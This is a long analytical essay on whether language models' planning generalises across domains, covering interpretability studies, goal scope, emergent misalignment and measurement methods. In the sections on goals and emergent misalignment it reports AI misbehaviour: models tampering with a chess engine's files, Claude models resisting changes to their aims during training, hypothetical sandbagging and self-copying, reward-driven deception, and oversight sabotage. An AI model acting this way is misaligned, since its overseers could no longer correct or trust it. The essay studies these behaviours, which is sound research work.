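Yin and colleagues argue that their gains reflect better reasoning and not just better formatting. Only 1.8% of the original model's answers were correct but badly formatted, so fixing the format could add little. Reasoning errors fell from 27% to around 20%. The trained models also solved more competition problems than the original, even when each model had 32 attempts. This is convincing evidence that the models reasoned better, but pretraining could still explain the gains, because a model can reason better by applying familiar methods more consistently.

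The pretraining explanation is therefore compatible with the idea of a shared method. Training on puzzles may teach a model to check its work and abandon bad ideas, while pretraining supplies the theorems it works with. The toy calculation likewise separated a shared planner from the objects and rules of each domain. This division would explain why skill spreads easily to subjects the model has read about, but not why it spreads so little to riddles that state their own rules. A model may need practice at a particular kind of deduction to solve those riddles, an explanation closer to Ngo's view that ability follows training.

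The two accounts differ most over domains that pretraining barely covered. If training only draws out what a model has read, its planning should be poor there, however much it practises elsewhere. Gemini's results in the four domains it didn't recognise are evidence against a strict version of this view, because random names removed most of the clues linking the problems to its training. Results in the two newly written domains are weaker evidence against it, since plenty of text discusses hospital beds and servers.

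Even if the explanation from pretraining is right, it may still be hard to keep a planner narrow. People have written at length about fraud, persuasion and computer security, so a language model's pretraining data covers the domains in which its planning would be most dangerous. Training it only on deliveries might weaken its planning in those domains, as happened to Liu and colleagues' agents, or strengthen it, as happened to mathematics. In either case, the model would have had much of the relevant knowledge before the delivery training began.

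## Whether models reuse the same internal machinery for planning

A language model that can plan both parcel deliveries and hospital bed assignments might use one planner for both or a separate method for each. We can't tell which from test scores, even in experiments that train a model on one subject and test it on others, because a large enough collection of separate methods can solve the same problems as a shared planner.

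Whether a model uses the same machinery to plan different tasks matters to anyone who wants to keep its planning narrow. If it plans deliveries and frauds with separate machinery, developers could in principle remove the machinery for fraud and keep the rest, but if it uses the same machinery for both, removing its ability to plan frauds would also ruin its ability to plan deliveries. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which is the case.

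### Reading a plan and changing it

While a network works on a problem, each of its internal units takes a numerical value, called its activation. Researchers can look for a plan by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the network's future behaviour from its activations. For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It then picks the answer with the highest total. A probe this simple can't do much planning itself, so if it predicts correctly, the network probably already contained the information.

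Finding information in a network with a probe doesn't prove that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many steps ahead, although the model isn't planning.

Researchers therefore also intervene, changing activations while the network is running to see whether its behaviour changes. They can disable a unit by setting its activation to zero, add a pattern that represents a different plan, or copy in activations from a run on another problem. If adding the pattern for "right" makes a network turn right when it would have turned left, the pattern can cause turns, not just accompany them.

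### Plans in a box-pushing game

The most detailed evidence of planning inside a network comes from the puzzle game Sokoban. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network trained on the game by reinforcement learning for 250 million steps. The network had no built-in search procedure or model of the game, so it might have been using rules of thumb rather than planning.

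The network has three layers, each with 32 activations for every square of an 8-by-8 board. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the activations for one square, which way the network would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. Other probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given the board itself instead of the activations. Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

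The network built these routes gradually, several at a time, working forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one that worked. When the researchers made it stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its plans became more accurate.

To test whether the plans affected the moves, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They tried this on 200 levels with two routes for the player and 200 with two routes for a box. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when random patterns of similar strength were added instead.

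| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's patterns | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's patterns | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The network evidently acts on the plans that the probes found. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a similar network in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* and found a plan that predicted the network's moves about 50 steps ahead.

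In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then worked out much of how such a network builds its plans. It has 96 channels, each a grid with one activation per square, and 59 of them store planned routes. One channel, for example, is active wherever a box is due to move right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing so to a random 37 of the route channels lowered it by 41.3%.

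The connections between channels extend the routes. In a channel for moving right, an active square activates the square to its right, where the box would end up. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and cancel it, so the network can abandon a dead end. If there are two routes for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

This planner is highly specific to Sokoban. Much like the fused planner in the earlier toy calculation, the connections that carry out its search also encode what a push does in the game, so none of this machinery would help with hospital beds. It can still handle larger Sokoban problems. It was trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but a 40% increase in the strength of the connections that extend routes allowed it to solve a level on a 40-by-40 board.

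The network had trained only on Sokoban, so we can't infer that broader training would also produce fused planners. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another network of the same design that plays a small version of Pac-Man. A stronger test of whether games share planning machinery would need one network that had learned both.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models learn many domains at once, so they are a better place to look for shared machinery. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku often selects a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. They used an auxiliary network to break the model's activity into features, patterns that each represent a recognisable concept, such as a particular word. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Features for "rabbit"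 and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, which ended with "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words leading up to it to fit. They also activated the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

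Not all models work this way. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, which on its own would suggest that all three plan ahead. But when Ma and Rui copied in activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Google's Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, in up to 63% of attempts. The same intervention had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line.

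A much smaller Gemma model, with 2 billion parameters, also completed the carrot couplet with "habit". In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) found that the model's features for the word had no effect until the last moment, so it had improvised the rhyme. Among 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, they identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second item. It wrote a comma partly because it was going to need a "1" later in the line, and suppressing the feature for "1" made it close the bracket instead, which broke the program. Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model planned and when it improvised.

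Hanna and Ameisen came closest to comparing planning mechanisms across tasks in the same models. They studied five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a model completed a sentence about someone who handles financial records, and had to select the noun "accountant" before it could write "an" in front of it. The largest model usually succeeded, and suppressing its "accountant" features made it less likely to write "an". The models used similar features to choose between "is" and "are" before a number. In couplets, however, the larger models kept track of the rhyme but showed little sign of shaping the rest of the line to prepare for it. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models have "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of a unified mechanism.

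This favours Ngo's view that a system learns each ability when training rewards it. But the tasks were all about wording, and choosing "an" requires looking only a word ahead. A model can do that without comparing alternative sequences of actions, which is the hard part of planning a delivery. *What's the Plan?*, a study of many language models, has a similar limit. It reports that the same kind of intervention can change both a planned rhyme and a planned answer to a question, but this doesn't establish that the models plan both with the same parts.

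Research on problems more like deliveries has revealed more about how models represent a domain than about how they search. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on valid plans for problems such as Blocksworld leads it to represent whether an action is allowed and whether certain facts hold. A probe can sometimes distinguish valid actions from invalid ones even when the model's output doesn't. A model could represent all this and still keep acting without reaching the goal, as the small model trained on ten domains did in Rover and Briefcase.

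### Shared and specialised parts of language models

Studies of other kinds of reasoning cover a wider range of tasks. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 short tasks in four groups: language, physical reasoning, social reasoning and formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code). For each task, the researchers identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most, then overwrote those neurons' activations and tested the model on all the other tasks.

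Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on tasks from the same group and 2.5 points on tasks from other groups. For the neurons behind formal reasoning, the losses were 32.0 and 3.0 points. So a single model can have largely separate machinery for different kinds of reasoning without being designed that way.

The groups are broad, however. Arithmetic, logic and code share neurons in these models, just as all three engage the multiple-demand network in the human brain. If planning follows the same pattern, a model might use much of the same machinery to plan proofs and deliveries, and partly different machinery to manipulate people. But none of the 46 tasks tests planning, and each requires the model to predict only the next word or piece of a word.

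The method could also miss a shared planner. Han and colleagues scored each neuron by comparing two versions of a problem, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and multiplying the difference in the neuron's activation by how sensitive the answer was to that neuron. A neuron that behaves identically in both versions scores zero, even if it is essential. Machinery for searching or keeping track of steps might well run the same way in both versions, in which case the method would not detect it.

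Whether tasks seem to share machinery also depends on the size of the parts researchers examine. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They first divided each model into between 234 and 1,188 large components. Disabling the components that mattered most for one task reduced performance on the others almost as much. The average difference was 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on how they chose the components.

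When Li and Subramani looked at individual neurons instead, they found that each task depended mainly on its own set of neurons. But the important neurons also varied between examples of the same task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the important neurons in a typical example.

Some of the sharing probably comes from very simple operations. According to *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023), models reuse basic components, such as those that detect a repeated word, in many tasks. A model could use such components to plan both deliveries and fraud and still have a separate planner for each, just as two computer programs can both use addition.

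Mixture-of-experts models split parts of the network into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each word to only a few of them, so different domains could use different experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that three such models used mostly the same experts for exam questions in nine subject areas, from mathematics to law. The average overlap between areas was about 0.87, on a scale where 0 means no experts in common and 1 means the same experts. Two areas that each used eight experts and shared seven would score 0.78.

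The same small group of experts handled most of the processing in every subject area. Wang and colleagues' examples suggest that this group handles logic and sentence structure, while other experts supply knowledge of particular subjects. This resembles a shared planner that draws on separate domain knowledge. But the researchers may have exaggerated the overlap by generally recording the routing at the last word of a question, when a model is about to choose an answer whatever the subject. Each expert also contains many neurons, so two subjects could use different neurons in the same expert.

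### Disabling a planner in one domain

No study seems to have traced a single planning mechanism across unrelated domains. Researchers could do this by finding the mechanism a model uses in one domain, disabling it, and measuring how much planning ability the model loses in others. This would resemble the study of R.M., whose brain injury impaired his reasoning about cheats but not about dangers, except that the researchers could choose what to damage.

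Suppose an open model plans deliveries, hospital beds and business negotiations well. Researchers could start with pairs of delivery problems that use the same trucks and cities. The obvious next step always works in the first problem of each pair, but in the second it leads to a dead end, which the model can avoid only by looking ahead. The model has to read the problem and know what trucks do in both cases, so components that matter only in the second are good candidates for the ones that carry out the search. The researchers would then alter the plan those components represent and check whether the delivery route changes to match.

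Researchers looking for the mechanism a model uses to plan deliveries would need to test many kinds of delivery problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 86 pairs, the mechanism found for one variant accounted for the model's behaviour on the other, but not vice versa. A mechanism found in one kind of delivery problem might not be the one the model uses for every kind, let alone for negotiations.

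Next, the researchers would disable the mechanism and retest the model in all three domains. They would also test it on tasks that require no planning, such as translation, in case the damage was general, and compare the results with disabling the same number of random components. Let *d* be the fraction of its delivery score that the model loses, *x* the fraction it loses in another domain, and *c* the fraction it loses on tasks without planning. A rough measure of sharing is then

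(*x* − *c*) / (*d* − *c*)

This measure is near 1 if the other domain depends on the mechanism as much as deliveries do, and near 0 if it doesn't depend on it. For example, the model might lose 50% of its delivery score, 42% of its hospital score, 5% of its negotiation score and 4% of its translation score. Subtracting the translation loss from each of the others gives a measure of 38/46, or 0.83, for hospital beds and 1/46, or 0.02, for negotiations. Deliveries and hospital beds would then share most of a planner, and negotiations would use something else. The researchers should then repeat the experiment starting from negotiations, because these might have a planner of their own that deliveries also depend on.

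A model with disabled components might compensate by writing out more reasoning steps. The researchers would therefore have to test it with and without written reasoning, and check whether those components also help it choose which step to write next.

If disabling the delivery planner also made the model much worse at negotiating but no worse at translating, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's common core, at least in that model. If the model could still negotiate well, developers might be able to remove one kind of planning and keep the other, without first training the model to confine each ability to chosen parameters.

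## Whether a capable planner acts and sets goals outside its domain

A model that uses one planner for everything might still plan only what people ask it to. The haulage firm's language model could plan a wedding, but it might never start planning one unprompted. That depends on what its training has led it to aim at.

### An AI raised inside a game

In the same conversation in which they discussed how children become honest, Alexander asked Yudkowsky to imagine an AI of human level or slightly above, trained inside Minecraft, a video game in which players dig for materials, make tools and fight monsters. The AI earns rewards for accomplishments such as finding diamonds or slaying dragons. Alexander asked what it would come to want. It might pursue only the next accomplishment on the list, or it might acquire separate drives for things that usually help, such as food, good tools and experience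 points, much as people have appetites instead of a single wish to leave descendants.

Yudkowsky said the answer depended on whether the AI was good only at Minecraft or could learn most things that people can. For the first case he imagined "AlphaMiner", a system built around a search procedure like AlphaZero's. He expected its plans to match the rewarded accomplishments quite closely, because training would expose and remove any other tendency that lowered its score. The possible faults he described were all about Minecraft. AlphaMiner might have strange blind spots, and if it relied on a learned predictor of the game, its search might also favour plans that look good only because the predictor is wrong about what kills a dragon.

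His answer about the general player is more surprising. He thought developers could "possibly get away with" training one if several conditions held:

- The AI can practise a great deal without being able to harm its operators or break the larger system.
- The environment in which people use it behaves exactly like the one in which it trained.
- The reward captures everything they want.
- The AI's general intelligence does not exceed the human level.

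Further training would then gradually remove any unwanted tendencies that appeared in the game. Yudkowsky worried that no known task that meets these conditions could protect the world from other powerful AIs. So even he did not think that general ability is enough to make a system plan beyond the game.

Alexander mostly asked questions and made no firm prediction, but he came away with the impression that even fairly weak systems would be more like single-minded planners than like people with many drives. Yudkowsky agreed about systems built around a search procedure, but thought GPT-2, an early language model, pursued outcomes far less than a person does. He illustrated the difference with a blender, which is good at blending apples without having that as a goal. If it spat out oranges, climbed off the counter, broke into the place where the apples were and blended them, and did this in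 several houses from different starting positions, one would suspect that it was aiming at blended apples.

### What it would take to leave the game

Yudkowsky also described how a more dangerous version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, might behave. It might play badly on purpose so that people kept challenging it, which would let it win more games in total. Or it might exploit a security flaw to copy itself onto other people's servers and play there. For a system to do such things without anyone having trained it to, all of the following would have to be true:

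1. It can plan outside the game.
2. It knows enough about players, servers and operators to predict how they would respond.
3. It has some way to affect them, such as sending messages or running code.
4. Its goal includes something that outside actions can increase, such as the total number of games it wins.
5. Training has not removed its tendency to take such actions.

AlphaGo lacks the ability and the knowledge to act outside Go. For the general Minecraft player, Yudkowsky relied on training to remove the tendency to act outside the game, but he doubted that training could do the same for systems that do valuable work in the real world. In 2021, Ngo mainly doubted that a planner would have the knowledge and goals to act outside its domain, because he didn't expect training on short, bounded tasks to produce a self-model or long-term aims.

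Goals are the hardest part to settle, because the same training can fit a narrow goal and a broad one equally well. Suppose the Minecraft player collects 40 diamonds per game. After training, someone connects it to the internet, and it finds that it could take over a server and play 1,000 more games if it gave up 5 diamonds now. If its goal is diamonds in the current game, it compares 35 with 40 and declines. If its goal is diamonds in all games, it compares 40,035 with 40 and accepts. Training never included such a choice, so it neither rewarded nor penalised reaching outside the game, and both versions would have played identically and earned the same rewards.

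### Reasons to expect broad goals

Ngo later co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), which argues that trained systems will favour broadly scoped goals. These are goals that apply over long periods, on large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. The paper assumes a general AI that developers have trained with human feedback on a wide range of computer tasks, so its argument is less of a reversal of Ngo's earlier position than it seems.

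They argue first that systems learn goals in terms of general concepts, which carry over to new situations. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it then followed them in French too. A more advanced system might similarly apply the goal of following instructions to longer and more ambitious tasks than those in its training. In a similar way, some people who grow up wanting the approval of those around them later seek it from millions of strangers. But the French example resembles Yudkowsky's red and blue cars, because changing the language of an instruction hardly changes what it means to obey it, whereas going from a conversation to a ten-year project changes much more.

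Another argument is that a goal with fewer restrictions may be simpler to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is shorter than "follow instructions until a particular time". In the Minecraft example, though, simplicity could favour either goal. Leaving out "in this game" makes the goal shorter to write down, but a system that cares about all future games has to represent things that never appeared on its screen.

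Ngo and colleagues also expect developers to give systems broad goals directly, by training them to do novel research or run large organisations. I find this the most convincing of their reasons, since it doesn't depend on how goals generalize. It also fits Ngo's earlier view that the danger comes mostly from training on long-term goals.

Training might even favour broad goals among those that developers don't want. If a system with such a goal plans only for the next reward, it acts on the goal during training and receives a low reward, so training changes the system. If it instead plans far ahead and understands that it is being trained, it can behave well until training ends and keep its goal. A broad goal could survive training this way, but only if the system had already acquired both the goal and a good understanding of its situation.

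### Goals that stay with the task

The same argument partly supports the other side. A system that never plans beyond its current task has no reason to hide anything, so ordinary training can correct it. It also has limited need for power. Ngo and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but they note that a coffee-fetching robot needs to survive only until the coffee arrives. If developers reward a dispatch model for each day's deliveries and start afresh every morning, nothing in its training favours plans for next year.

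Small experiments show that an agent can learn the wrong goal without learning a broad one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open boxes with keys in a game that had more boxes than keys, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent kept skilfully collecting keys it had no use for. It had learned to collect keys as an end in itself. This goal didn't extend beyond the game, but the agent couldn't have understood anything outside the game.

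A capable system can act outside its domain even when its goal is narrow. In a 2025 update to their paper, Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models played against a chess engine. Some of the models tampered with or replaced the opposing program, although nobody had suggested this. As far as anyone could tell, their only goal was to win at chess, but their plans included actions on the computer's files. A chess engine like Stockfish could never do this because it can only choose chess moves, so narrow abilities are a stronger protection than narrow goals.

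The update also cites work by Greenblatt and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude models. In some of their tests, the models reasoned explicitly about what would happen after the current conversation and acted to keep training from changing their aims. This is closer to a broad goal than cheating at chess is, because the models were protecting an outcome beyond their immediate task.

### Insecure code and bad character

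Experiments can partly show what a system does where its training gave no guidance, and researchers have run some by fine-tuning models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. In the best-known experiment, reported in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them.

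The model went on to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mentions praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The effect seems to depend on whether the training answers look like an attempt to harm the user.

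Costa and Vicente repeated the experiment with four models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026). They asked each model eight open-ended questions, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better conduct.

| | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
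| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Every model got much worse after training on insecure code. For Qwen3, training on secure code caused about a third as much decline, so some of the decline came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the flaws in the code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect without code, by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding another model for wrong answers. This matters for planning because developers often train planners with rewards, and a reward contains much less information than a set of examples.

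But when OpenAI's researchers rewarded models for cheating on real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, without becoming broadly malicious. Cheating is the more realistic case, since developers don't usually reward bad advice on purpose but may well reward a program that only appears to work.

### How far the behaviour spreads

Models deliberately trained on bad advice in one domain still answer most unrelated questions acceptably. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misaligned answers to 26.8% of unrelated prompts after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after reckless sports advice.

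The rate of harmful answers depends partly on how closely a new question resembles the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured this resemblance in the original model, before any harmful training. They averaged its activations on the training prompts and calculated how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts furthest away tended to produce the fewest harmful answers. The average correlation across 12 combinations of model and training data was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The researchers grouped up to 20 prompts and used the network layer that gave the best result, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well.

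The form of the training data also matters. Li and colleagues found that the same content caused about half as much misalignment when it was written as code instead of advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the length of the training answers strongly affected how quickly good examples could reverse the harm. Behaviour therefore seems to spread most readily to situations that resemble the training.

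That pattern can make a model look narrower than it is. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained six models on bad advice mixed with ordinary chat, and only one then misbehaved noticeably on unrelated questions, in 18% of its answers. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing in good data may hide the problem rather than contain it. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

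The same thing happened with code. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when it had to write its answer inside a Python template. The questions weren't about programming in either case. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would wrongly conclude that its bad behaviour was confined to code.

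More careful training may not prevent the spread. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several schedules for how fast a model learned from risky financial advice. None produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better elsewhere. In most of their experiments with different models and data, the better a model learned its narrow task, the worse it behaved on other questions.

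Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that rewarding one kind of bad answer strengthens a character who also gives other kinds. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar patterns in other models to stories about villains and domination.

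Li and colleagues object that a model playing a villain should be villainous everywhere. Harmfulness was consistently related to distance from the training data in the fine-tuned models, but not in models they instructed to be evil. This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but the model could still adopt a character only in some contexts, which would also explain the fishing trips.

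### Why a disposition is not yet a plan

Fine-tuning changed what these models tended to do much more than what they could do. Costa and Vicente gave their models 228 questions from a standard knowledge test and found no detectable loss after training on insecure code. The models already had broad abilities, and narrow training changed how they used them in many other areas. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a system will behave as before outside its domain just because training never rewarded it for acting there.

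The implications for planning are much less direct, because most of these tests collect single replies to questions. A model can suggest robbing a bank without predicting what would happen or choosing any steps towards it. A tendency to give nasty answers doesn't amount to a goal either. A system with a goal, like the blender that keeps finding its way to the apples, should reach similar outcomes from different starting points and find another route when something blocks the first.

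One of Li and colleagues' results suggests that these models have no such stable goal. The researchers added a few random tokens to the end of a question, which barely changed its meaning. The harmfulness of the answers to the same question then had an average spread of 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. A planner steadily pursuing a harmful outcome would have little reason to answer so differently because of a few random tokens.

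The training data also limit what the experiments imply for an honest business. A haulage firm that fine-tunes a model on sound delivery schedules is closer to the secure-code case, where the GPT models behaved as well as before. The risk is greater if the firm rewards low complaint numbers and the model learns to hide the complaints form. The firm could test whether that habit had become a goal by moving the model to a different job, such as handling refunds, and blocking the easiest way to keep complaints down. If the model repeatedly found other ways to suppress complaints, it would be planning towards the same end in a domain where nobody had trained it to.

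## How the scope of a model's planning can be measured

A haulage firm that has trained a language model to plan deliveries has to test it on problems from other domains to find out what else it can plan, because its delivery work won't show that. The firm then has to compare the results with what the training achieved on deliveries.

### Testing inside and outside the trained domains

The firm should choose its domains before it sees any results, so that nobody can later drop those with inconvenient results. Suppose it chooses deliveries, ferries, hospital beds and internet traffic. It trains one copy of the model on the first two and another on the last two, then tests both on new problems from all four, with a program to check every plan. In each domain, the firm can then compare a copy trained on that domain with one that wasn't.

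Comparing two copies of a model on the same problems avoids mistaking easier problems for greater planning skill. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36 of 45 problems in Miconic, a domain about lifts, but only 25 of 45 in Floortile, where robots paint a floor. The conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved all 45 lift problems but only 21 of the floor problems, so Gemini probably scored higher on the lift problems just because they were easier.

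The firm still needs domains of roughly matched difficulty, because if every copy scores 0% or 100%, the test can't distinguish them. A single planner is a poor guide to difficulty. LAMA, another conventional planner, solved every lift problem but only 15 of 45 in Spanner, where Gemini solved all 45. The firm can match problems more safely by using several kinds of solver, including the model itself before training.

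Each problem should come in two versions, one with its ordinary names and one with random strings. If the copy trained on deliveries solves 40% of hospital problems with ordinary names and 10% with random ones, most of its success probably depends on information about hospitals in its training data. If it solves 40% of both versions, it is more likely to be using the rules stated in the problem. At least one of the unfamiliar domains should be newly written, because Gemini recognised some domains even with random names.

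A score of zero is strong evidence of a low success rate only if the test is large. Belcamino and colleagues gave their small model 250 problems from each of two new domains, and it solved none, so its true success rate in either domain is unlikely to be above 1.2%. With only ten problems, the same score would have been compatible with a success rate of about 26%.

### The transfer ratio

To measure how far the effects of training spread, one can compare what a model gains in domain B from training on domain A with what it gains from training on B itself:

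transfer ratio from A to B = (gain in B after training on A) / (gain in B after training on B)

A ratio of 1 means training on A helped with B as much as training on B did. A ratio of 0 means training on A didn't help with B, and a negative ratio means it made the model worse at B, as happened to Liu and colleagues' agents.

Yang and colleagues trained copies of one model on four subjects. For every pair of subjects, their results give the ratio of the gain from training on the other subject to the gain from training on the tested subject itself. Training on logic raised the mathematics score by 24.2 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 25.7, a ratio of 0.94. Training on mathematics raised the logic score by 9.0 points, while training on logic raised it by 76.6, a ratio of only 0.12.

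| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Science | 0.81 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Logic | 0.94 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Puzzles | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The ratio of 0.94 is probably too high a measure of how much reasoning carried over from logic to mathematics, partly because the starting scores were noisy. All four copies began as the same model, but the copy trained on logic started at 36.4% in mathematics and the copy trained on mathematics at 40.6%. If we measure both gains from the average starting score of all four copies, they are 20.9 and 26.6 points, and the ratio falls to 0.79.

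The model may also have learned to present its answers properly. A checker gives no credit for a correct solution if it can't find the final answer, and training on any subject with checkable answers can fix that. A useful control would be another copy that earns a reward for laying out its answer correctly, whether or not the answer is right. If *c* is the control's gain in B, researchers can subtract it from both parts of the ratio:

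(gain in B after training on A − *c*) / (gain in B after training on B − *c*)

If the control gained 15 points in mathematics, for example, the ratio would fall from 0.79 to 5.9/11.6, or 0.51.

A control for format would not remove the effect of the mathematics that the model probably read in pretraining. This effect could be large, since the transfer ratio from ordinary chat requests to mathematics in Yin and colleagues' results is 0.93 (7.6 points against 8.2). Researchers could therefore use a copy trained on chat as a second control, or measure transfer to a newly written domain that the model can't have read about.

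A low transfer ratio can also be misleading. The copy trained on logic probably learned tricks specific to riddles about knights and knaves, which would lower the ratio by raising the gain that training on other subjects has to match. And if a model already has a shared planner, training on mathematics may add only mathematical knowledge, so the ratio for logic would be close to zero even though both subjects use the same planner. Because the ratio measures how far the effects of training spread, researchers also need the model's scores in unfamiliar domains to find out how widely it can already plan.

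### Time horizons in different domains

Outsiders usually can't train copies of a commercial model, but they can compare its performance across domains if they have a common scale of difficulty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating its success rate to human time. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

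probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*β* log₂(*t*/*h*)))

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. With a typical *β* of 0.6, a model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model works on them, and models usually finish much faster than people. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A long task has to be hard to split up, like debugging a system in which each repair reveals new faults. Completing long tasks therefore usually requires a model to keep track of what it has tried and revise its approach, which makes the horizon more relevant to planning than scores on short questions.

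When two tasks take people equally long, one can still be much harder for a model than the other. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. These were mostly software tasks, so a model's abilities can be very uneven even within one broad domain.

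METR considered any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured on its earlier set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The update added tasks that would take people far longer and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review.

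METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). At the time, frontier models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Horizons for self-driving doubled only about every 20 months.

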